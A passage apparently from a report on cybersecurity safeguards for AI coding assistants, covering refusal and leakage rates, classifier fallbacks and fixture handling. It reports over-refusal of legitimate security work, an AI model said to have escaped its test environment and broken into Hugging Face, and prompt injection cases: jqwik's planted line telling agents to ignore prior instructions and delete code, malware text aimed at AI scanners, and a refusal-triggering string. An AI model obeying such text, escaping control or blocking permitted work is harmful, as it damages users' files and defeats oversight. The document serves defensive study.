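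Kryukov and Petrov's task shows that wording may matter even when the work is a repair. A penetration test report describes flaws by how someone could attack them. Kryukov and Petrov suggest that Fable 5 mistook a security task for a security problem. It made no changes to the code in three runs, though they don't explicitly say it refused. This was only one of their 21 tasks, but it accounted for three of Fable 5's six failures in 63 runs.

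These tests also differ in what counts as a refusal. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a flagged request to Fable 5 through the API ended in a refusal unless the tester had enabled a fallback. In Claude Code, Opus 4.8 answered instead, and only a separate log entry recorded the switch. Compagna used Claude Code and reports finding no cybersecurity flags either, so hidden switches are unlikely to explain his result. However, he says he inspected the conversations and does not mention checking the log.

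A long task is also more likely to be blocked at least once than a single request is. Suppose a hypothetical classifier blocks 1% of an agent's steps, each independently of the others. A 100-step task would then have a 0.99^100, or about 37%, chance of finishing without a block, so about 63% of such tasks would need a fallback. For the same reason, the 74% on SRE Bench doesn't mean that the classifier blocked 74% of requests. SRE usually stands for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running, so many of the people affected by such blocks may not think of their work as security.

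Vals AI's scores give some idea of how much the fallbacks reduce performance. Fable 5.1 and its fallback models together completed 22.9% of the SRE Bench tasks. When Vals AI counted every task that used a fallback as a failure, the score dropped to 10.69%. These percentages imply that the system completed about 32 of the 195 tasks that used a fallback (16%) and 28 of the other 67 (42%). The fallback models are weaker, but the tasks that triggered the classifier may also have been harder, so the switch may not account for the whole difference.

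Anthropic's own test of its classifiers is the closest of these to everyday coding. The company sampled security-related traffic from two older models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. On these, Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked significantly less than Fable 5's but more than those on Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. Using real work is a considerable strength, but the language model may have excluded some legitimate sessions. If a developer's session included a working attack string for her tests, it might not have looked purely defensive, and a block on it wouldn't have counted as a mistake.

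Classifiers can also misidentify the subject of a request. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes a test called Agents' Last Exam, in which Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks and flagged science questions as "cybersecurity or biology". So the message a user sees may not show what triggered the block.

All these figures reflect the safeguards in place when they were measured. The June tests came before the stricter classifier that Anthropic introduced when Fable 5 returned to the market at the start of July (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). Fable 5.2 has since brought the 60% drop in cybersecurity blocks, but we can't assume the SRE Bench figure fell by the same proportion, because the drop may be larger for some kinds of work than for others. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) still describes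 Fable's cybersecurity safeguards as strong.

### What practitioners report

Security teams say refusals mainly slow them down. Talos, the threat research group at the network equipment company Cisco, calls this the "safety penalty" in an August 2026 opinion article. When a model won't explain a working exploit or untangle disguised malware, an analyst has to do the work by hand, possibly during an attack.

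The article's main example is from July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Cisco Talos, Hugging Face asked its usual commercial model to help investigate, and the model refused. The company lost time switching to GLM-5.2, a model it could run itself. This is a second-hand account of one incident, but it shows how much harm a refusal could do in an emergency.

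Cisco Talos also argues, as do Campbell and colleagues, that attackers face no such penalty because they can choose models with few restrictions. This is convincing when attackers are satisfied with those models. An attacker who wants the most capable commercial model faces the same safeguards as the defender and may find it harder to get verified access. The argument is strongest for material that any model can produce, such as textbook payloads.

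The article gives no measured refusal rate. It advises security teams to measure their own, which is sensible because the published rates vary a lot with the type of work.

### How far the results carry over to fixtures

If the developer types a short request for script injection payloads into a chat window, it resembles the competition prompts that contained attack vocabulary. By the researchers' count, models from 2024 refused 30.5% of those prompts, but some of them asked for attack tools, so the refusal rate for textbook payloads could well have been lower. Judging by Anthropic's results for harmless requests in general, Fable 5.1 would probably comply, and its classifier is more likely than the model itself to block the request.

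If she asks a coding agent to add tests for her filter, her request is closer to Compagna's repairs and to Anthropic's sample of defensive coding. Compagna's refusal rate of zero is encouraging, but it is probably too low an estimate for test fixtures. A successful fixture puts an attack in the file instead of safe code, so a classifier that reads the model's answers as well as the requests is more likely to react to it than to a repair.

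A team that wants many realistic payloads for a detector is in a worse position. Its requests are mostly attack text, with less ordinary code around it, so they may look more like the cybersecurity questions that Fable 5 reportedly refused. It would be wrong to apply that near-100% refusal rate directly to the team's requests, because nobody has published the questions.

Refusal counts also miss test files that contain a harmless placeholder instead of a payload, because a program that searches for "I can't help" will count them as helpful answers. A good measurement would have to run the tests. Researchers could ask assistants for fixtures in projects with known flaws, record every refusal and fallback, and run each test on the flawed and the repaired code, as von Arx and colleagues did. A placeholder would fail this check.

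A team can do a small version of this with its own requests, but a small sample can miss a low refusal rate. If an assistant handles 50 fixture requests without a refusal, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%, because that rate would produce no refusals in 50 independent requests about one time in twenty. The team should also count fallbacks separately from refusals, because a fallback model may write a textbook string well but do worse on the code around it.

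## How often does harmful help get through, and how do the two errors trade off?

In a test of Anthropic's coding agent with no safety classifier running, the company's recent models helped with 9% to 16% of malicious requests and about 97% or more of legitimate ones. Classifiers sharply reduce harmful help but also block more legitimate work. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm the payload could do.

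### What counts as a leak

To measure how often harmful help gets through, researchers need a set of requests that an assistant should refuse, a grader to judge the answers, and a rule for scoring answers that help only partly. All three affect the measured rate.

A set of blatant requests, such as those for ransomware, gives a lower leakage rate than a set of ambiguous ones. The rate also depends on the company's policy, which determines which requests belong in the set. Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same safeguards as Fable 5, except that Opus 5 lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code, so the same search could be a leak from Fable 5 but good help from Opus 5. Similarly, a test input that gets past the developer's comment filter is a leak under a policy against all exploit code, but not under Anthropic's current policy, which allows inputs that demonstrate a flaw.

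Results for one type of task may not apply to another. Anthropic compared four Claude models in September 2026, and Opus 5 refused the fewest malicious requests when the models worked as coding agents but the most when they operated a computer through its screen and command line. In the computer-use test, Opus 5 refused 93.75% of 112 harmful tasks, compared with 85.71% for Mythos 5.1.

Some graders count only complete attacks. In one of Anthropic's tests, an automated attacker makes up to 400 calls to a protected model, and a program checks whether the attack achieved its goal. The result is hard to dispute, but an answer that completes most of an attack counts as safe if the attack fails. Other graders read the answer for harmful detail. Anthropic deliberately grades its test of single harmful requests strictly. Mythos 5.1 sometimes declined the explicit request but then gave related practical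 detail, and many of these answers counted as harmful even though they discouraged the activity.

Suppose an assistant receives ten malicious requests, refuses six, partly answers three and fully answers one. The leakage rate is 10% if partial help counts as safe and 40% if it counts as harmful. Anthropic recently chose to count partial help as harmful in its tests of influence campaigns. For payloads, that stricter rule makes sense when the missing part is easy to supply, as with an attack that lacks only the target's address.

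A model can also look fairly safe or very vulnerable on the same test, depending on whether researchers count attempts or scenarios. Gray Swan ran the older of its two automated attackers on Fable 5.1, with 200 attempts at each of the 40 coding scenarios. About 9% of the attempts succeeded, but 31 of the 40 scenarios had at least one success.

### Testing both errors on the same models

The most useful published test for coding agents measures both leakage and over-refusal. In it, Anthropic gave each model Claude Code's standard tools and instructions and two sets of 61 prompts. The malicious set included requests for malware, code for denial-of-service attacks and software for monitoring people without consent. The other set covered dual-use and benign work, such as running network scanning tools, testing websites for vulnerabilities and analyzing penetration test output. Anthropic ran each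 prompt ten times, for 1,220 tests per model, without the extra safeguards that a deployed model may have.

| Model | Malicious requests refused | Dual-use and benign requests helped |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% |
| Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 99.0% |
| Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% |
| Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 96.9% |

For Mythos 5.1, these percentages work out to about 59 leaks in 610 malicious tests and 10 failures in 610 legitimate ones. Anthropic's averages don't show how the leaks were distributed. They could all come from six prompts that the model nearly always answered, or from 59 prompts that it answered once each. The first pattern would suggest that the model accepts a few types of request that its testers consider malicious, and the second that its refusals are unreliable in general.

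Each set has only 61 prompts, so small differences mean little. On malicious requests, Mythos 5.1 and Sonnet 5 differ by 0.4 percentage points, or about two tests. Opus 5's refusal rate is 6.7 points below Mythos 5.1's, or about four prompts, and this difference is more likely to be real.

Opus 5 gave harmful help more often than Mythos 5.1 but failed fewer legitimate users, which is the expected trade-off. But a model that is better at distinguishing malicious requests from legitimate ones can reduce one error without increasing the other. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 refused the same share of malicious requests, while Sonnet 5 failed about three times as many legitimate ones.

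Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests in Claude Code much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones.

Another comparison shows the trade-off within a single model. Anthropic ran its general over-refusal test and a counterpart test of harmful requests, each with and without the claude.ai system prompt, which includes safety instructions. Neither test is specific to cybersecurity.

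| Model | Harmful requests answered, without → with the prompt | Harmless requests refused, without → with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% → 0.47% | 0% → 0.34% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% → 0.46% | 0.01% → 0.59% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% → 1.46% | 0.09% → 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% → 0.80% | 0.59% → 1.54% |

For all four models, the prompt reduced leakage and increased over-refusal. Leakage fell by many more percentage points than over-refusal rose, but harmless requests are far more common in practice, so the rise in over-refusal can affect more people than the fall in leakage.

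### How many refusals fall on legitimate users

Suppose that people send a coding agent a million security-related requests, of which 1% are malicious. The 1% is only an illustration. At Mythos 5.1's rates in the Claude Code test, the model would help with 970 of the 10,000 malicious requests and refuse 9,030. It would also fail 1.6% of the 990,000 legitimate requests, or 15,840. If every failure is a refusal, the share of refusals that fall on legitimate users is

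15,840 / (15,840 + 9,030) ≈ 64%

So a model that handles more than 98% of legitimate requests correctly could still be wrong in most of its refusals. The result depends strongly on how common malicious requests are:

| Malicious share | Malicious requests helped | Legitimate requests failed | Share of refusals that fall on legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97 | 15,984 | 95% |
| 1% | 970 | 15,840 | 64% |
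| 10% | 9,700 | 14,400 | 14% |

A strict model may be the right choice even when a high share of its refusals are mistaken, because a leak may do much more harm than a refusal. If 1% of requests were malicious, Opus 5 would help with 1,640 of them and fail 2,970 legitimate ones. Choosing Mythos 5.1 instead would prevent 670 leaks but fail 12,870 more legitimate requests, about 19 for each leak prevented. Mythos 5.1 is therefore better only if the average leak does more than about 19 times as much harm as the average failure.

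For any two models, the break-even ratio is

(1 − p) / p × (increase in failure rate) / (decrease in leakage rate)

where p is the share of requests that are malicious. Here it is 99 × 0.013 / 0.067, or about 19. It would be about 194 if one request in a thousand were malicious, and less than 2 if one in ten were. These ratios are rough because the difference in failure rates comes from only about eight tests.

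Adding a system prompt can cause fewer refusals for each leak prevented than using a stricter model. If the rates for Fable 5.1 applied to the same million requests, adding the prompt would prevent 486 leaks and cause 3,366 refusals, or about seven refusals for each leak prevented.

These calculations assume that malicious requests resemble the ones in the tests. Real attackers choose their own wording, and models can be more likely to comply when a harmful request is framed as legitimate, as Anthropic's reviewers found with Mythos 5.1. The over-refusal rate also depends on which legitimate requests are counted. Requests for code unrelated to security would almost never be refused, so including them would make over-refusal look much rarer even though people who work on security would be refused just as often.

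The ratio also shows why strictness should vary with the payload. A leaked textbook script does less harm than the few minutes' delay a refusal causes the developer, so even a break-even ratio of 2 would be too high to justify refusing. A working attack on an unpatched product could do thousands of times as much harm as a refusal, so a model could be right to refuse such requests even if many of them are legitimate.

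### What classifiers change

When a classifier also screens requests, harmful help gets through only if both the model and the classifier miss the request, but a legitimate request fails if either blocks it. Suppose a classifier misses 5% of malicious requests and blocks 10% of legitimate security requests, and its mistakes are independent of the model's. Combined with Mythos 5.1, it would reduce leakage from 9.7% to about 0.5% and increase failures from 1.6% to about 11.4%. In the million-request example, leaks would fall from 970 to about 49, and failures would rise from 15,840 to about 113,000.

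The leakage estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the model and the classifier make errors independently. A request that looks harmless to the model may also look harmless to the classifier, so the real reduction in leakage could be smaller.

Fable 5.1's classifiers got the maximum score on Anthropic's own test of harmful requests in the prohibited and high-risk categories, so that test can no longer reveal the remaining gaps. Anthropic described Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards as extremely difficult, but not impossible, to break. It also reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June changes and considered both versions extraordinarily strong.

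Outside companies have tried to get harmful help from Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 automated and handwritten prompts and got nothing that an attacker could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker asked 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use ones, and got useful information for none of the harmful questions and two of the dual-use ones.

A system that refused everything would have done at least as well on these tests, and Anthropic gives no over-refusal rate alongside the results. The nearest figure for Fable 5.1 comes from Vals AI, whose tests triggered a fallback on 74% of tasks in a benchmark of mostly operational work. The low leakage and the high fallback rate come from different testers and different requests, so they don't show how the two errors trade off. Measuring that would require running a benchmark that covers both errors, such as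 FORTRESS, on the deployed system and counting refusals and fallbacks separately.

Anthropic's launch figures for Fable 5 have the same limitation. Safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions, and many of those sessions were probably legitimate. If the rate was 4% and the safeguards caught every malicious session, three quarters of the affected sessions were legitimate if 1% of all sessions were malicious, and 97.5% were legitimate if only 0.1% were malicious. If the safeguards missed some malicious sessions, the legitimate share was even higher.

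The 99% block rate that Anthropic reported after the June changes is even narrower, since it covers only the technique Amazon's researchers had found.

One argument for Fable's wide safety margin is that it limits what attackers gain from small jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks only get a model to answer requests just inside the area its classifiers normally block. If most requests in that area are harmless, such a jailbreak helps an attacker very little. Some blocks on legitimate users therefore provide protection even when nobody making requests in that area is malicious. A simple count of leaks and refusals misses this benefit, and it doesn't show how wide Anthropic should make the margin.

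Both errors are less serious when a fallback model answers the requests that classifiers block. In Anthropic's tests of offensive ability, Fable 5.1's classifiers triggered so consistently that the model performed almost the same as its fallback, Opus 4.8. An attacker might still get some help, but no more than by using Opus 4.8 directly. The developer with the comment form can also still get her scripts. Researchers will overstate the harm to her if they count every block as a refusal. They will also miss any harmful answers from Opus 4.8 if they count every fallback as safe.

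The trade-off has probably improved since September. Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests overall than Fable 5.1 in early testing across the consumer site, Claude Code and Cowork (another Anthropic product). Simply making the classifiers more lenient should have let more harmful help through as well, but Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, which suggests that the classifiers have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. However, robustness usually refers to withstanding deliberate attempts to defeat the safeguards, so the claim doesn't establish how often ordinary malicious requests get through.

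Information from outside the conversation can also reduce both errors. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says the company is working on classifiers that use signals about how much it can trust an account. A long record of ordinary work could help separate honest users from attackers, but new users have no record, and an attacker could take over someone else's account.

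### How much harm a leak does

Leakage rates usually count a textbook script and a new attack on a widely used product equally. Anthropic's draft severity scale offers a way to separate them. It grades jailbreaks on four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do as much | Output is expert-level or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
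| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attacker needs skill and many attempts | It works almost immediately |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or only a trusted reporter knows it | It is already public |

The sum of the scores gives a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the level if the scores understate the danger, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0.

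Without this stopping rule, the scale would overrate jailbreaks that produce standard payloads. Suppose a widely known jailbreak makes an assistant write a textbook script on the first try. It would score high for ease and discoverability. But the attacker could have copied the script from a public collection, so the capability gain is zero and the other scores don't matter.

The same output can also become less serious over time. In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, the capability gain fell to zero once every scanner could detect the flaw. The same may be true of a regression test for a newly repaired flaw. On the day of the repair, a working demonstration could save attackers time while many users still run the old version. Once public tools include the attack, somebody may still use it on a system that nobody has updated, but they don't need the assistant to do so.

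Novel payloads vary more in how much harm they can do. An input that defeats only the developer's own filter works on one site, and only until she fixes the flaw. If an ordinary scanner would have found that input, the assistant adds little or no capability. An input that exploits an unknown flaw in a popular library is much more serious, because thousands of sites may have the same flaw and existing tools may not find it. Anthropic allows reviewers to raise the severity level for a new, hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely used software, even if the jailbreak that produced it is narrow or unreliable.

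The risk from a set of new prompt injections is harder to judge, and the number of payloads is a poor guide to it. Attackers gain almost nothing from rewordings of a known instruction, although the variety helps the team testing a detector. But they could gain a lot if the set contains a new approach that works against many assistants.

Of the four jailbreak criteria, capability gain applies best to individual payloads. Ease of weaponization and discoverability describe how easily someone can use and find a jailbreak, which a user who simply asks for a fixture doesn't need.

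The scale is likely to understate some harm for two reasons. First, it gives more weight to output that helps experts than to output that helps only novices. This is sensible when the worst attacks require expertise, but a little help to many unskilled attackers could add up to serious damage. Second, its baseline includes other companies' publicly available models. If each company treats a capability as harmless once its competitors offer it, the baseline can keep rising without anyone deciding the capability is safe to release.

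Current models differ enough in what they can find to affect how much a leak matters. Pogorelec describes an Anthropic benchmark of 1,829 previously published vulnerabilities, of which Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards disabled, found 81.3%. On this measure, the weaker model can find most of what the stronger one can. An unnamed security firm also told Anthropic that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found were missed by every other leading model it tested. A leak of those bugs could matter most, because an attacker with access to the other models would gain much less from a leak of the rest.

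### The objection from freely available models

Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with suitable hardware can run these open-weight models outside the developer's control, without the developer's classifiers, and can retrain them to refuse less. Critics can therefore argue that refusals by commercial assistants are pointless, because attackers will use open-weight models and the refusals will hinder only defenders.

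About 100 cybersecurity leaders made a related argument when the US government restricted Fable 5 in June. They called for an end to the ban, arguing that it disarmed defenders while the Chinese company Zhipu AI filled the gap with its GLM-5.2 model (Stan, 2026, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*). They were objecting to the loss of a whole model, which is a much greater burden than an occasional refusal.

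Anthropic's own investigation that month supports part of the objection. Kimi K2.7 identified the same vulnerabilities that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to find, and wrote the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. Its developer, Moonshot AI, is a Chinese company known for publishing its models' weights. If Fable 5 had refused the request, that could have inconvenienced an attacker, but they could still have got the same result from Kimi K2.7.

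The reply is that a refusal is pointless only when an open-weight model can do the same task. If a commercial model can find a flaw that no open-weight model can, refusing still protects people until open-weight models catch up, and defenders can use the delay to find and repair the flaw. The delay is less useful if the commercial model refuses defenders too, which is the main argument for giving them verified access.

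Even where an open-weight model is good enough, using it may take more effort than using a commercial one. The attacker has to run a large model or find a company that hosts it, and may need more attempts to get a working result. This can deter an unskilled attacker or slow a large campaign, but it won't stop a well-funded group. A commercial provider can also look for patterns of misuse across an account, which nobody can do when an attacker runs a model privately.

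Defenders too can switch to open-weight models, as Hugging Face did during its July incident. The harder it is to switch, the more refusals hinder both sides. The objection is strongest when attackers can switch more easily than defenders, which is plausible for coding agents. An attacker can choose a permissive model in advance, whereas a developer may run into a refusal halfway through a task, and her employer may allow only one assistant.

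The objection holds for standard payloads even without open-weight models, because public collections already contain those payloads. It is weakest for new attacks on widely used software, where the strongest commercial models may still be ahead of open-weight ones. As open-weight models improve, commercial assistants will have fewer payloads worth refusing, because attackers will be able to get more of them elsewhere. This has already happened with Log4Shell, where the capability gain from an assistant's help has fallen to zero.

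## What goes wrong when an assistant reads files full of payloads?

Once a project contains payloads, its coding agents will read them. An agent may open a test file to add a case, or run the tests and read the output, which often includes the input that made a test fail. The payload then enters the model's context, the text it uses to choose its next step. The agent may follow instructions in the payload, or the payload may trigger a safety classifier that interrupts the work. Some attackers now exploit both weaknesses by planting text in malware for the models that inspect it.

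The developer with the comment form doesn't need to worry much that the assistant will obey her fixtures, because they are scripts, which a browser would run but a language model only reads. A team testing a prompt injection detector has more reason to worry, because its fixtures are instructions written for language models.

### The jqwik case

jqwik is a library for testing Java programs. On May 25, 2026, its maintainer, Johannes Link, released a version that printed an extra line whenever someone ran their tests. The line told coding agents to disregard their previous instructions and delete all jqwik tests and code. A person watching the tests in a terminal wouldn't see it, but it stayed in the logs and in the output that agents read.

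Two days later a developer, Ramon Batllet, noticed the odd line in his build logs after an automatic update. He inspected the package, found the code responsible and reported it to the jqwik project. The security company Snyk reports in *Protestware by open source maintainer to hinder agentic coding* (2026) that Claude Code flagged the instruction the first time it ran the tests, declined to follow it and traced it to the library. Snyk thinks the incident did little damage, but warns that a weaker agent could have deleted people's work.

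Link considers generative AI unethical. *protestware for coding agents* (2026) quotes him describing the line as "openly communicated resistance". Batllet replied that he didn't object to the resistance, only to its form, because it would harm the person whose files the agent deleted. HD Moore, who runs the security company runZero, told TechSpot that it "just seems mean". Others took Link's side. OSnews scorned the complaint, which it described as four very long AI-written posts. Link said he was getting threats and wouldn't comment further until he had consulted a lawyer.

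He documented the behavior and, in the next version, changed the line to an instruction for agents not to use jqwik and to ignore its test results, with no mention of deleting anything. That version also no longer hid the line by default. At least one other project's maintainer said he would look for a different testing library.

Security tools were unlikely to catch the change. According to *protestware for coding agents*, package scanners look for signs such as network calls, file changes and disguised code, and printing an English sentence involves none of these. The package would also have passed checks on its origin, because its real maintainer had released it in the usual way.

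jqwik's line wasn't a fixture, but a fixture can reach an agent by the same route. If a test of an injection detector fails and prints its input, the agent that comes to fix the test will find a hostile instruction in the middle of the output.

### How often agents obey

Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark gives some idea of the risk. It contains 1,804 attacks that Gray Swan chose from public competitions because they worked against several models. The attacks cover 37 scenarios in which the agent writes code, uses other tools or operates a computer. Anthropic reports that an attacker would succeed 0.1% of the time against Fable 5.1 with one attempt, and 1.0% of the time with 15. With 15 attempts, the success rate was 9.2% against the best model from another company and between 24% and 53% against most of the rest.

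Even a low chance of obeying each payload adds up when an agent reads many of them. An agent with an independent 0.1% chance of obeying each of 100 injection fixtures would have about a 10% chance of obeying at least one. This estimate is probably too high for most test suites. Gray Swan's attacks target the agent that reads them, whereas a typical fixture might contain instructions for an email assistant to forward messages, which a coding agent may be unable to do. The estimate is more realistic for a team whose product protects coding agents, because its fixtures contain instructions that the team's own agent can carry out.

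### When a classifier interrupts the work

Gray Swan ran the benchmark with Anthropic's blocking classifiers on. Roughly half of Fable 5.1's coding runs fell back to the older Opus 4.8, compared with under 10% of runs in the other two settings. Across all three settings, 23% of runs fell back, down from 60% for Fable 5.

Anthropic attributes the fallbacks to its cyber and biology classifiers but doesn't break them down by trigger, which could have been the planted attack, the coding task around it or something the model wrote. Other tests of Fable 5 suggest that the attacks were a major cause. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the model fell back on only about 8% of tasks in a general index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis, and Endor Labs saw no blocks when the model repaired vulnerable code.

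However, the scenarios in the other two settings also contained attacks but rarely caused a fallback. Perhaps attacks on coding agents look more like hacking, or perhaps the classifiers trigger more easily when there is code nearby. They sometimes trigger on command-line work unrelated to security, as Fable 5.1's lower score on Terminal-Bench showed. Running the same coding tasks with the attacks removed would help separate these explanations, but Anthropic reports no such comparison.

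The figure of one half therefore shows only that fallbacks can be common when an agent works on code while reading hostile text, as it does when it maintains a detector's tests. It doesn't estimate how often a folder of fixtures would cause a fallback. Fable 5.2's classifiers block less, so fallbacks have probably become less common since September.

A fallback may also make the agent more likely to obey what it reads. In Anthropic's separate coding tests with Gray Swan's automated attackers, every successful attack on Fable 5.1 came through the fallback model:

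| | Older attacker | Newer attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requests that Opus 4.8 answered | 95% | About 64% |
| Requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself | 369 | 2,826 |
| Successful attacks on Fable 5.1 itself | 0 | 0 |
| Success rate over all attempts | 9.3% | 56.9% |

The classifier meant to prevent misuse was thus sending hostile text to a model that was easier to trick. The comparison may exaggerate the difference between the models, since Gray Swan trained the older attacker against earlier Claude models, and the requests that set off the classifier may have contained the stronger attacks. The competition attacks also succeeded at nearly the same rate against both models, once in 1,653 runs for Opus 4.8 and four times in 5,471 for Fable 5.1, although paddo describes the pattern as covering all the successful attacks in Anthropic's tests.

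Without a fallback, the work may stop. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for developers who build on its models, explains that after a classifier refuses, the refusals continue until the developer's software removes or rephrases the message responsible, or clears the conversation. An agent that opens a fixture file early in a session could therefore get stuck on every later step, even those unrelated to the fixtures. Such a refusal also arrives as a technically successful response, so a team that monitors only errors won't notice it.

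### Text planted for the model that inspects malware

Many security teams ask language models whether a suspicious file is malicious, and attackers have begun to include text aimed at those models. In 2025, Check Point Research described an early case in which malware contained instructions for an AI analyst to report that it had found no malware.

In March 2026 Cloudflare (2026), which runs a large network for delivering websites, found scripts on its platform with thousands of lines assuring AI reviewers that the code was safe. To measure the effect, its researchers added similar notices to 100 scripts that they already knew to be malicious or abusive, and asked seven models to judge them. Cloudflare doesn't name the models. These are the shares of scripts that each model recognized as malicious:

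| Model | No notices | Some notices | Very many notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier 1 | 67% | 67% | 76% |
| Frontier 2 | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| Frontier 3 | 62% | 67% | 75% |
| Cheaper 1 | 90% | 67% | 72% |
| Cheaper 2 | 65% | 75% | 91% |
| Cheaper 3 | 72% | 67% | 68% |
| Cheaper 4 | 59% | 65% | 72% |

The notices badly misled the model that had performed best of the seven without them, but most of the others became more likely to flag scripts. The average detection rate was 68% with no notices, 67% with some and 75% with very many. Cloudflare also highlights a group of tests in which detection averaged only 53%, but this group contains a different mix of scripts. Among scripts of similar size, adding some notices changed the detection rate by at most about seven percentage points.

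Every script in the study was malicious, so the models may just have become more likely to flag anything with a safety notice. An honest developer may well add a comment saying that a fixture is harmless test data, and a model that has learned to treat such comments as a sign of malice could wrongly flag her test suite.

Other attackers try to stop the model from answering. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) describes a version of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through JavaScript packages. This version carried text meant to trigger a model's safeguards, so that the model would refuse before reporting the malware. Cohen, a researcher at the security company JFrog, gave the file to several models. Claude's safeguards blocked the analysis in every setup he tried, and Gemini's blocked it through the API but not in the chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a locally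 run Qwen model identified both the malware and the planted text.

This was one file, and vendors adjust their safeguards often, so the results can't be used to rank the models. The blocked models weren't necessarily fooled, since in some cases Cohen could watch a correct analysis forming before the safeguard replaced it with a refusal. The danger comes from scanning software that treats a missing answer as a clean result.

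A model may also refuse to inspect malware for reasons other than planted text. AppSec Santa asked Claude Code to explain a malicious install script from another compromised package, and got a block with a link to Anthropic's verification program. The question was about how the script stole login tokens, so the classifier may have reacted to the question as much as to the file.

Conventional tools still work on files like these. Cohen notes that a package supposedly containing only type definitions (descriptions of data for programmers' tools) ran a script during installation, which was suspicious regardless of how a language model interpreted it. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026), a post on Bruce Schneier's security blog, quotes an analysis that describes the trick as practical only against systems that rely on a language model first.

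### Labeling and storing fixtures

The simplest precaution is to label the payloads as material to analyze. Cohen recommends that software pass a suspicious file to a model inside a clearly marked block and state that nothing in the block is a request. A team can do the same for its fixtures by adding a note to the agent's standing instructions that names the folder and tells the agent never to follow anything written there.

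A label makes mistakes less likely but can't rule them out, because a model still reads the label and the payload as one stream of text. A label also doesn't prove that a file is harmless, and Cohen gives "known-good test fixture" as an example of what attackers write to get a clean verdict. The label should therefore come from the team's own instructions, and a scanner that checks outside code should ignore any such label in the file.

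Storing payloads encoded or encrypted gives stronger protection. The test decodes each one in memory just before use, so the stored payload looks like meaningless characters to an agent that opens the file, and to most other software.

Antivirus software is another reason to store some fixtures this way. It may quarantine or delete a file that matches a known sample, even in a test folder, and it will normally do this to the EICAR file. A test may then fail for no obvious reason on one developer's computer and pass on another's. Ordinary injection strings cause less trouble, since antivirus products mostly look for malicious programs and documents. Scanners for code repositories tend to look for things such as leaked passwords and keys, and may raise an alert about a fake key in a fixture. GitHub's scanner lets a project exclude folders from these alerts.

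Encoding fixtures prevents human reviewers, as well as the assistant, from reading them. In 2024, a maintainer of XZ Utils, a widely used compression library, turned out to have hidden parts of a backdoor in binary files that looked like test data. Textbook strings are harmless to store, so readable, clearly labeled files are probably better for them. Encoding makes more sense for malware samples and for injections that might work on the team's own agents. Each encoded file needs a plain description and a record of how it was made, so that a reviewer can check it.

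### Limiting what the agent reads and does

An agent that is redesigning a settings page doesn't need to read attack strings. Some coding agents, including Claude Code, let developers block access to chosen files or folders. This makes the agent less likely to obey a payload or have its work interrupted, but the payloads can still appear in test output. A team can prevent that by having failed tests print a fixture's name or number instead of its text.

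If the agent has to work on the fixtures, the team can limit the damage it could do by obeying a payload. After the jqwik case, Snyk advised developers to run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with few permissions, and to restrict their ability to change files while tests run. With these limits, an agent that falls for an instruction to delete files during a test run can't carry it out. Snyk also recommended searching a project's history for unexplained deletions. Classifiers can still be triggered in a sandbox, because they react to what the model reads and writes.

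Anthropic runs prompt injection probes, which check the results of an agent's actions for planted instructions before the model uses those results. In the tests with the newer automated attacker, the probes reduced the success rate against Fable 5.1 from 57% to 13%. Claude Code's default mode adds a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both the probes and the classifier. A similar combination stopped every attack in 110 web browsing scenarios. These results cover only attacks, so they don't show how often the probes would flag a legitimate fixture, which may be indistinguishable from an injection.

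Cohen's most important advice for software that screens files with a model is to treat the model's refusal as no result. The software should then pass the file to another kind of scanner or to a person. Cloudflare suggests removing comments before the model sees the code, and asking about a specific kind of abuse instead of whether the code is harmful in general.

### Strings that trigger a refusal on purpose

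Developers also need to check that their software handles refusals from a model. A September 2025 version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* gave them a test string for this. Any prompt containing the string produced a refusal, so nobody had to write a harmful request to get one. The EICAR file similarly triggers virus alerts without real malware.

Like other fixtures, the string worked wherever a model read it. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, warned that anyone able to place it in a document, a log or a shared chat could make a service that relied on Claude keep failing until someone removed the string from the conversation. *The Refusal String Attack* (2026) gives a first-hand account of an agent whose sessions ended every time it fetched a Wikipedia discussion page where somebody had left the string.

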